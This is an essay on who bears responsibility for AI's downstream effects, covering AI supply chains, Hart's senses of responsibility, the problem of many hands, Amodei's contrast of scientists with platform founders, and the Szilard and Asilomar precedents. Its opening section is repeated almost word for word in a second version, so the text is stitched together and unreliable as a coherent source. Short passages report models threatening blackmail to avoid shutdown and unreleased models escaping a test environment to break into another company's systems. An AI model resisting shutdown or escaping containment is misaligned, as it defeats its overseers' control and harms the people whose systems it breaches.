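# Who answers for what AI does: researchers, platform companies and openness in AI labs

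## What responsibility means when a system passes through many hands

Responsibility for the downstream effects of artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject in ethics, law and public policy. Downstream effects are the consequences, intended or unintended, of a finding, model or product after it leaves its makers. A model here is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The same speech model can restore a patient's lost voice and let a criminal impersonate a stranger's daughter.

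People who build AI systems disagree about how responsible they are for the effects of those systems. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has contrasted scientists with the founders of social media platforms in this respect. Others in the field place responsibility with whoever puts the technology to use, and some think commercial pressure determines how companies behave, whoever is in charge. The disagreement is partly about what people owe each other, but it also arises because "responsible" has several meanings and because people who do very different jobs are lumped together.

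### The people and the companies

A university researcher's main product is a published paper, and the university seldom earns much from what others build on it. A researcher in a company lab may do the same science and write for the same conferences, but the employer sells products based on the results and can decide what to make public. Frontier labs also have safety teams that test the company's own models for dangerous abilities and advise on their release. These researchers have very unequal control over what happens next, so a claim that "scientists" accept responsibility needs to specify which scientists.

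A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, trains the most capable general AI models. A platform company runs a service, usually funded by advertising, where very many people post, find or exchange content. The classic difference is that users make a platform's content, such as the posts on Facebook, whereas a lab's own model generates its answers.

The line between AI labs and platform companies has blurred. Meta runs Facebook and trains models, and Google owns both YouTube and DeepMind. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, regulate or otherwise deal with one another in AI. It notes that OpenAI alone is a research lab, a supplier of models to other firms and the operator of a chatbot. In its data, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses OpenAI's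 models through a Microsoft licence. ByteDance is also one of the 36 model developers from which the mapping began, so the same company is a platform owner, a customer and a rival. The full network is presumably denser, because private deals do not appear in public documents.

A deployer is the person or firm that uses a model in a product or task, and may not be the model's developer.

How a developer releases a system determines much of what the developer can do about it afterwards. Publication means making a finding public, usually in a paper that describes a method well enough for others to repeat it. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run or alter the model on their own machines. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, pausing between them to watch for harm. Restricted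 access means giving a model only to chosen users, or only through a service the developer controls. A developer who runs the service can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

### From paper to user

An invented case shows how knowledge and control shift as a system changes hands. Three university researchers, hoping to help patients with throat cancer, publish a method for copying a person's voice from ten seconds of recording. They can foresee that someone could use a copied voice to impersonate its owner and commit fraud, but they have no idea who will do it or how. Almost all their power to prevent it comes before publication, when they can delay, leave out the code or withhold the paper. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that researchers should think through misuse at this stage, while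 conceding that they can do little about a person determined to misuse the work. Dent puts more weight on candour. The people who adopt a technology generally cannot judge its assumptions themselves, so those who have the information must volunteer it.

A frontier lab then reads the paper and trains a far better model on thousands of hours of speech. Its safety team can copy voices without permission and measure, rather than guess, how often listeners fall for them. The lab also has the widest choice of precautions. It can decline to release the model, require a recorded statement of consent from each speaker, or add an inaudible mark that identifies the sound as synthetic. If it publishes the weights instead, users can remove most of these measures.

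If the lab keeps the weights and sells access to the model, other firms send it text and get speech back. The lab then has accounts and logs, so it can spot a customer who clones four hundred voices in an afternoon, but it cannot hear the telephone calls in which somebody plays the results.

A greeting-card company buys access to a lab's model and builds an app for spoken birthday messages. Its staff know things the lab does not, such as who the customers are and what the app is for. They can insist on proof of consent before anyone uploads a voice. They know little about how the lab trained the model, and possibly little about how the lab configured it. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions that firms attach to language models, points out that each organisation along the way can add instructions that change a model's behaviour, and that each sees only its own.

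The last person to handle the system is the user, who takes a clip of a young woman from social media, clones her voice, and uses it to call her father and beg for money. The user foresees the harm exactly and could prevent it by not making the call. The father could also prevent it by hanging up and calling his daughter, but he has the least information of anyone involved and has never used the app.

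So those closer to the user can foresee the harm more clearly, while those near the start have the most power to stop all harms of that kind. The card company could have blocked this fraud, while the researchers and the lab could have blocked thousands of frauds along with thousands of good uses.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, a second adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the patient data for the adaptation. Hopkins and colleagues compare these contributions to ingredients in a soup rather than Lego bricks, because they blend together and nobody can tell from the finished model which one caused a fault. A developer usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers. Beyond that, two components may overlap or interact without the developer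 knowing there is anything to check. Developers also have less control, because a supplier may change a model in a way that no later adjustment can undo. The paper also found that explanations of a system's decisions became less faithful as the supply chain grew longer and wider, which makes failures harder to reconstruct.

Rules often make the firm that uses an AI system answer for its risks, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise only from interactions between several suppliers' technologies, and may stay hidden until the system is in use. The paper would keep that firm mainly responsible, but would also hold developers and integrators responsible where they shaped the risk.

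When a model does damage before release, the developer cannot shift responsibility to a customer. In July 2026, according to press reports in the dataset that Cen and colleagues assembled, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who lost his ship, using "responsible" to refer variously to the captain's duties, his part in causing the wreck, and his liability for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's distinctions to AI and gives conditions for each. In everyday terms, being responsible for something can mean having caused it, deserving blame for it, having had a duty to prevent it, or owing compensation for it.

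One sense of being responsible for an outcome is having caused it. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether an actor's contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The method, the trained model, the app, the stolen clip and the telephone call were together enough to produce the fraud, but without the method, the rest would not have been. The university researchers are therefore a cause, as are the lab, the card company and the caller. Because this sense requires no bad intention and doesn't rank causes, it includes people far removed from the fraud but settles little about who should answer for it.

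**Deserving blame** has stricter conditions. The person must have been a cause, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. They must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another. The caller clearly meets every condition. The researchers acted freely and could foresee misuse in outline, so whether they deserve blame depends on what ordinary care in publishing requires. That standard changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm that spread much faster than expected. Worms were new then, so it was debatable whether the programmer had been negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse now. For the same reason, a voice-cloning paper from the first years of the technology and one from today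 may deserve different verdicts.

Responsibility can mean **having a duty to prevent** harm. This duty comes with a role and exists beforehand, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the card company gave an engineer the job of building the consent check and the engineer skipped it, the engineer failed in that duty. But Porter and colleagues add that an assigned duty has to be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a manager had also ordered the engineer to launch by Friday, and the check needed a month, the company assigned the duty badly and the manager shares the blame.

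**Owing compensation.** The father wants his money back, but the caller has vanished. In common-law countries, he would usually sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Employers are legally liable for their employees' wrongs at work. If a court found that the engineer owed people like the father a duty of care, and that skipping the consent check caused the loss, the card company would normally have to pay, even if its directors had never heard of the check.

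The four senses thus point to the researchers, the caller, the engineer and the company, but the senses are linked. According to Porter and colleagues, blame and liability each require both causation and a breach of some duty or standard. Arguments about AI often get these links wrong. One side shows that a lab's model was a cause and concludes that the lab is to blame, while the other shows that a criminal is to blame and concludes that the lab had no duty.

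The driver in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash had used computer-assisted mode in conditions for which Tesla had not designed it. As Dent recounts, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found no safety defect in the software, which implied that the driver was responsible. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the automatic controls had played a major part because the car let the driver use them in those conditions. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerned whether the product was defective, while the second concerned what caused the crash and what safeguards were missing.

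### The problem of many hands

Even when the different senses of responsibility are separated, there may be too many candidates for each. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together distorts the idea of responsibility. Thompson preferred to keep asking what each person caused and chose.

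Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, revisits her argument. It describes the problem at four levels: no single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, software relies on other software, and hardware may itself be at fault. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers now reuse whole trained models as well as code, and each of those models was already the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm to its source as a technical problem that people can solve, which is a useful corrective to the view that nobody could ever know.

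The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. Any one of these failures alone might have killed nobody. Each person involved played only a small part, and many could have acted differently.

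In the invented fraud, the researchers only described a method, the lab supplied a general tool, and the card company had one bad customer among many thousands. These facts don't show that the researchers and companies had no obligations. In practice, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the harm rather than spreading evenly. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent but object to the driver alone carrying criminal liability.

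A second common excuse in research is that someone else would have published the work anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that if this excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others too, leaving nobody responsible. An act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been there to produce it. I think this defeats the excuse as a denial of responsibility, but a researcher who expects a rival to publish next month may still reasonably doubt that staying silent would protect anyone.

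## What responsibility means when a system passes through many hands

Responsibility for the downstream effects of artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject in ethics, law and public policy. Downstream effects are the effects, intended or not, that a finding, model or product has after it leaves the people who made it. A model here is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, the same speech model can restore a patient's lost voice and let a criminal impersonate a stranger's daughter.

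People who build AI systems disagree about how far they are responsible for the systems' effects. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has contrasted scientists with the founders of social media platforms on this question. Others in the field hold whoever uses the technology responsible, and some think commercial pressure determines how companies behave, whoever runs them. This is partly a real dispute about what people owe each other, but it also arises because "responsible" has several meanings and because people who do very different jobs are lumped together.

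### The people and the companies

University researchers mainly produce published papers, and their universities seldom earn much from what other people build on them. Researchers in a company lab may do the same science and write for the same conferences, but their employer sells products based on the results and can decide what gets published. Large AI companies also have safety teams that test the company's own models for dangerous abilities and advise on release. These groups of researchers have very unequal control over what happens to their work, so a claim that "scientists" accept responsibility should specify which scientists.

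A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains the most capable general AI models. A platform company runs a service where very many people post, find or exchange content, and usually earns its money from advertising. The classic difference is who makes the content. Users write the posts on Facebook, while a lab's model generates its answers.

The line between AI labs and platform companies has blurred. Meta runs Facebook and trains models, and Google owns both YouTube and DeepMind. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used over 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, regulate or otherwise deal with one another in AI. They note that OpenAI alone is a research lab, a supplier of models to other firms and the operator of a chatbot. One path in their data runs from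 OpenAI to Microsoft to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. ByteDance is also one of the 36 model developers from which the mapping began, so it is a platform, a customer and a rival at once. The real network is presumably denser, because private deals do not show up in public documents.

A deployer is the person or firm that puts a model to use in a product or task, and may not be the model's developer.

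The way a developer releases a system largely determines what the developer can do about it afterwards. Publication means making a finding public, usually in a paper that describes a method well enough for other people to repeat it. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run or alter the model on their own machines. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps and watches for harm between them. Restricted access means giving a model only to chosen users, or only through a service the developer controls. A developer who runs the service can cut off a customer's access, but can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

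### From paper to user

An invented case shows how knowledge and control shift as a system changes hands. Three university researchers publish a method for copying a person's voice from ten seconds of recording, intended to help patients with throat cancer. They can foresee fraud, since anyone who can copy a voice can pretend to be its owner, but not who will commit it or how. Almost all their chances to prevent it come before publication, when they can delay, leave out the code, or withhold the paper. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that researchers should think through misuse at this stage, but concedes that they can do little about a person determined to misuse the work. Dent puts more weight on candour. The people who adopt a technology generally cannot judge its assumptions themselves, so those who have the information must volunteer it.

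Engineers at a frontier lab read the paper and train a far better model on thousands of hours of speech. The lab's safety team can test the danger by copying voices without permission and measuring how often listeners are fooled. The lab also has the widest choice of precautions. It can decline to release the model, require a recorded statement of consent from each speaker, or add an inaudible mark that identifies the sound as synthetic. If it publishes the weights instead, users can remove most of these measures.

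If the lab keeps the weights and sells access, other firms send it text and get speech back. Its staff can then use accounts and logs to spot a customer who clones four hundred voices in an afternoon, but they can't hear the phone calls in which someone plays the cloned speech.

A greeting-card company buys access to the lab's model and builds an app for spoken birthday messages. Its staff know things the lab does not, such as who the customers are and what the app is for, and they can require proof of consent before anyone uploads a voice. But they know little about how the lab trained the model, and may not know much about how the lab has configured it. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions that firms attach to language models, likewise describes how each organisation along the way can add instructions that change a model's behaviour but sees only its own.

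The user comes last. He takes a clip of a young woman from social media, clones her voice and phones her father to beg for money. He knows exactly what harm the call will do and could prevent it by not calling. The father could have hung up and called his daughter, but he has the least information of anyone involved and never used the app.

People closer to the user can foresee a harm more clearly, but those near the start have the most power to prevent all harms of that kind. The researchers and the lab could have blocked thousands of frauds, along with thousands of good uses, while the card company could have blocked this particular fraud.

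Real products can be more complicated. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, a second adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the adaptation. The paper compares these contributions to ingredients in a soup. They blend together, so it is hard to tell from the finished model which one caused a fault. A developer usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but components from further back may interact in ways it doesn't know to check. The developer also has less control, because a supplier may change a model in a way that no later adjustment can undo. Hopkins and colleagues also found that explanations of a system's decisions became less faithful as the supply chain grew longer and wider, which would probably make failures harder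 to reconstruct.

Regulators often expect the firm that uses an AI system to manage its risks, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise only from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and may stay invisible until the system is in use. The paper would keep the firm using the system as the main responsible party, with developers and integrators sharing responsibility where they shaped the risk.

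When a model does damage before release, the developer cannot blame a customer. In July 2026, according to press reports in the dataset that Cen and colleagues assembled, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No card company or fraudster was involved in that incident.

### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who lost his ship, using "responsible" in different sentences to mean the captain's duties, his part in causing the wreck, and his liability for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's distinctions to AI and gives conditions for each. In everyday terms, being responsible for something can mean having caused it, deserving blame for it, having had a duty to prevent it, or owing compensation for it.

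They suggest that an actor is a cause if their contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The method, the trained model, the app, the stolen clip and the telephone call were together enough to produce the fraud, and without the method the rest would not have been enough. The university researchers are therefore a cause, as are the lab, the card company and the caller. Because this test requires no bad intention and doesn't rank causes, it includes people far back in the chain but settles little about who is responsible.

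Blame has stricter conditions. The person must have been a cause of the harm, been able to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. They must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another. The caller clearly meets every condition. The researchers acted freely and could foresee misuse in general terms, so whether they are to blame depends on what ordinary care in publishing requires. That standard changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm that spread much faster than expected. When worms were new, it was debatable whether the programmer had been negligent, but nobody would now accept the worm's unexpected speed as an excuse. For the same reason, a voice-cloning paper from the first years of the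 technology may deserve a different verdict from one published today.

A duty to prevent harm comes with a role, whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose the card company assigned one engineer to build the consent check, and the engineer skipped it. The duty was the engineer's. But Porter and colleagues add that an assigned duty has to be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the check needed a month and a manager had also ordered the engineer to launch by Friday, the company assigned the duty badly and the manager shares the blame.

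The father also wants his money back, but the caller has vanished. In common-law countries, he would usually sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. If a court found that the engineer owed people like the father a duty of care, and that skipping the consent check caused the loss, the card company would normally have to pay, even if its directors had never heard of the check. This is because employers are legally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work.

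In this one fraud, then, the researchers are a cause, the caller is to blame, the engineer holds the duty and the company pays. These senses of responsibility are linked, though. According to Porter and colleagues, blame and liability each require both causation and some kind of duty or standard. Arguments about AI often get these links wrong. One side shows that a lab's model was a cause and concludes that the lab is to blame, while the other shows that a criminal is to blame and concludes that the lab had no duty.

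Two US agencies investigated a fatal 2016 Tesla crash and reached different conclusions. The driver had used computer-assisted mode in conditions for which Tesla had not designed it. As Dent recounts, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found no safety defect in the software, which implied that the driver was responsible. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the automatic controls had played a major part, since the driver could switch them on in unsuitable conditions. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first addressed whether the product was defective, while the second addressed what caused the crash and what safeguards were missing.

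### The problem of many hands

Even after separating the senses of responsibility, an investigator may find too many candidates under each. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together distorts the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each person caused and chose.

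Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her argument. The problem arises at four levels: companies where no single person makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers writing separate parts, software that relies on other software, and hardware that may itself be at fault. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers now reuse whole trained models as well as code, and each of those models was already the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm to its sources as a technical problem that people can solve, which is a useful corrective to the view that nobody could ever know what caused it.

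The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several contributing factors: software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Any one of these failures alone might have killed nobody. Many of the people involved played only a small part, and many could have acted differently.

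In the invented fraud, the researchers can say they only described a method, the lab that it supplied a general tool, and the card company that it had one bad customer among many thousands. All of this is true, but it doesn't follow that they owed nothing. In practice, the person closest to the harm tends to get the blame. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone was held criminally liable; prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object to her bearing the liability alone.

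Researchers can also offer the excuse that if they hadn't published, someone else would have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that if this excuse clears one person, it clears all the others too, and then nobody is responsible. An act still counts as a cause if, in the absence of a rival act that would have had the same effect, it would have been necessary for the outcome. That seems right as a reply to someone who denies any responsibility, but a researcher who expects a rival to publish next month may still reasonably doubt that silence would protect anyone.

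Ignorance is also a weak excuse. In Thompson's view, executives who didn't foresee a particular mistake can't plead ignorance if mistakes of that kind were probable. By the same reasoning, the lab did not have to foresee this caller and this father to be responsible. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps identify who is responsible. Although nobody in particular is responsible for "voice fraud", somebody decided to launch a greeting-card app without a consent check.

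Even so, Thompson admits that the individual faults may not add up to the size of the harm. Thompson proposes appointing named people to watch how an organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, before the next failure. If they neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame. These overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, but Thompson sees that the two requirements conflict, since the best knowledge comes from inside. A frontier lab's safety team has that knowledge, but its salaries come from the company it is supposed to check. A university researcher is freer to speak and may learn what the model can do only after its release.

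## The case that scientists take more responsibility than platform founders

Dario Amodei contrasted scientists with social media founders in a *Wall Street Journal* interview in January 2026, during the Davos meeting of business and political leaders. Chiang reproduces an automatic transcript in *Read With Me*. Amodei described a long tradition of scientists "thinking of themselves as having responsibility for the technology they build, not ducking responsibility". He argued that scientists worry about what can go wrong because they set out to create something for the world. He thought the motives of entrepreneurs, particularly the social media generation, were very different. He said that different "selection effects" had operated on them, and that they had interacted with consumers differently, or "you might say manipulated" them. Amodei was repeating a point he had made to the interviewer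 the day before, which was why she raised the subject.

On this account, AI has leaders of both kinds because universities did much of the research until ten or fifteen years ago, but only the big internet and social media companies had the infrastructure and cash to build on it at scale. Amodei counted himself and Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who runs Google DeepMind, among the scientists, but named nobody in the other group.

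Amodei and Hassabis also shared a stage at Davos. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei says that Google and Anthropic are both led by researchers who focus on the models and on important problems in the world. He corrected himself mid-sentence, from the companies to "the research part of the company". The correction was necessary because Hassabis runs a research division inside a company that earns most of its money from advertising. Amodei predicted that companies led by such researchers would be the ones to succeed.

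Amodei heads Anthropic, which gains from the comparison. Business customers make up about 80% of its trade, according to Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026), and *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war* reports that within days Chris Lehane, head of policy at rival OpenAI, called Amodei's comments "elitist" and, when asked about Hassabis's doubts over advertising in ChatGPT, noted that Google is the biggest online advertising platform in the world. Lehane also had a product to defend, so what scientists have done is better evidence than what either man says.

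### Training, selection and the business model

Amodei's argument contains three explanations of why scientists might behave better, and they apply to different people.

Professional training would affect anyone who has had it, including a researcher at an advertising company. Scientists learn to report results that weaken their own case, partly because a colleague who repeats the experiment will find them anyway. Anthropic has shown something of this habit. In May 2025 it reported that some versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down, for example by saying they would reveal an engineer's affair. Amodei says such behaviour turns up in every company's models and that Anthropic always tells the public about it. But when Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had thwarted a large cyberattack in which AI did most of the work, Yann LeCun, then Meta's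 chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

Platform founders and scientists succeed in different ways, and this affects who ends up in charge. A young social media service had to grow fast to survive, and it grew by holding people's attention. A founder who stopped for a year to study the effects on teenagers would probably have lost those teenagers to a founder who didn't stop. The winners would then tend to be people whom such questions didn't much trouble, even if nobody was wicked. Scientists advance chiefly by earning the good opinion of people who are able to find their mistakes. But anyone who heads a frontier lab has also had to compete to raise billions of dollars and release models quickly, much as the platform founders did. Some platform founders also trained as scientists. Larry Page and Sergey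 Brin were doctoral students at Stanford when they created Google, and they built its advertising business after warning in a 1998 research paper that advertising would bias search engines against their users.

Anthropic's business model has nothing to do with science as such, and it would restrain a former salesman as well as a former physicist. Amodei told the *Journal* that "it's very hard to fight your own business incentives" and that it is easier to pick a business where you have less need to. Anthropic sells mainly to firms, so it doesn't have to keep a billion free users engaged. But this removes only one source of harm, the incentive to addict users such as teenagers. Firms buy AI partly to get work done with fewer people, and at Davos Amodei stood by his earlier prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years.

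Amodei's position is strongest if three things work together: training gives researchers the habit of asking what could go wrong, a different route to the top puts some of them in charge, and a business that doesn't depend on attention lets them act on their worries without going bankrupt. The claim is that scientists will see a danger sooner, and give up more to avoid it, than a founder who got rich from a news feed, even if they are not better people. The two precedents people usually cite, one from physics and one from biology, allow a rough test of this claim.

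### The fission papers, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, saw the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In the early 1930s he realised that if a neutron striking an atom freed two more, the process could sustain itself and release enormous energy. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history drawn from the participants' papers and interviews, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected Szilard of wanting money.

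In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction was possible only if the splitting released enough new neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that the splitting did release neutrons, and German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller pressed Fermi again. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

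Over the next few weeks, Szilard and his friends won over prominent physicists in Britain, a laboratory in Washington, the editor of the *Physical Review* and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr. They lacked only Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, and Joliot refused on 7 April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and he had seen a mistaken news release suggesting that Americans had already announced the key result. He also worried that coming second would cost his team the money it needed to develop nuclear power. His group's next paper, on 22 April, estimated the number of neutrons at between three and four. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and several in Germany wrote to their government about it. Nobody could enforce the embargo, so Joliot's refusal was enough to end it after a few weeks, and the Columbia group published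 too.

Szilard's second attempt went better. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard wanted the figure kept secret, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. In Weart's view, publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that in effect explained how to make plutonium, and it was not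 published until 1946.

In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these personal favours into a system. Journal editors agreed to send him papers on fission, and his committee circulated them by post and decided which to hold back. The government took no part. Breit offered authors eventual publication, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit, so they would not permanently lose credit. Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists who had not yet established a reputation.

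Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German bomb project, but that the delay may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Szilard fits Amodei's description very well. He foresaw the harm years ahead and gave up credit to prevent it. His colleagues fit it less well. Fermi and Joliot resisted secrecy partly because they were trained to see openness as the professional ethic, and Weart notes that even the scientists who felt most responsible for their discoveries found secrecy abhorrent. Szilard had neither a job nor a home in 1939, whereas Joliot, who refused to keep his results secret, had a laboratory to fund and the prospect of an industry. The possibility of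 a bomb prompted little soul-searching elsewhere either. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery in 1939, describes the analysis of its moral and political consequences as "neither widespread nor profound".

The secrecy was also meant only to keep the results from Hitler. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons in 1939, and several of the physicists who had kept quiet went on to help build them.

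### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

The biologists gave up experiments, whereas the physicists had given up mostly publications. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The experiment involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed and demanded that Berg stop the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

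Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal genes in bacteria. The technique now looked powerful enough to worry its inventors. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, chiefly those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or genes from tumour viruses. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, despite loud objections from some, that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

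Nobody could enforce the pause, yet Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that it was "universally observed". The guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 were tied to funding. They forbade some experiments and, as *Pathogen Security* explains, covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took federal funds for it. The NIH relaxed them as researchers came to understand the risks better, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

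Berg reports that scientists did hundreds of millions of such experiments over the next thirty years without any documented hazard to public health. By his own account, the people who had thought the work harmless turned out to be right, so this record doesn't show that the precautions averted a disaster. The pause gave scientists time to check, though it held up those who wanted to get on with their experiments, and Berg thinks it won the public's trust. It also kept legislators away. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". I'd still count Asilomar in the scientists' favour because they stopped before anyone made them, and platform founders would look much better if they had ever done the same.

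However, the scientists at Asilomar mostly asked whether something dangerous might escape from their own laboratories. They left out biological weapons, gene therapy and genetic screening, and Berg defends the omission by saying that these were still far in the future. Many of the harms people fear from AI come from what customers and strangers do with it, and the Asilomar scientists set no example for handling harms of that kind.

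### Objections and replies

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, supplied the best-known evidence against scientists. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He was explaining why opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded once physicists found an elegant design, and he said the atomic bomb had gone the same way. What happened at the University of Chicago's wartime laboratory partly supports his account. According to the CERN Courier, scientists there, including Szilard, began discussing the post-war uses of nuclear energy once they had largely solved their main technical problems. On this view, scientific training can make matters worse, because scientists are more drawn to a beautiful problem than other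 people are.

A defender of Amodei could answer that Szilard felt the same pull and still withheld his best paper. The claim also compares scientists with founders, so scientists who argue about consequences rather late may still do better than founders who never argue about them. That is fair, but it needs evidence about founders, and the stories of Szilard and Asilomar contain none.

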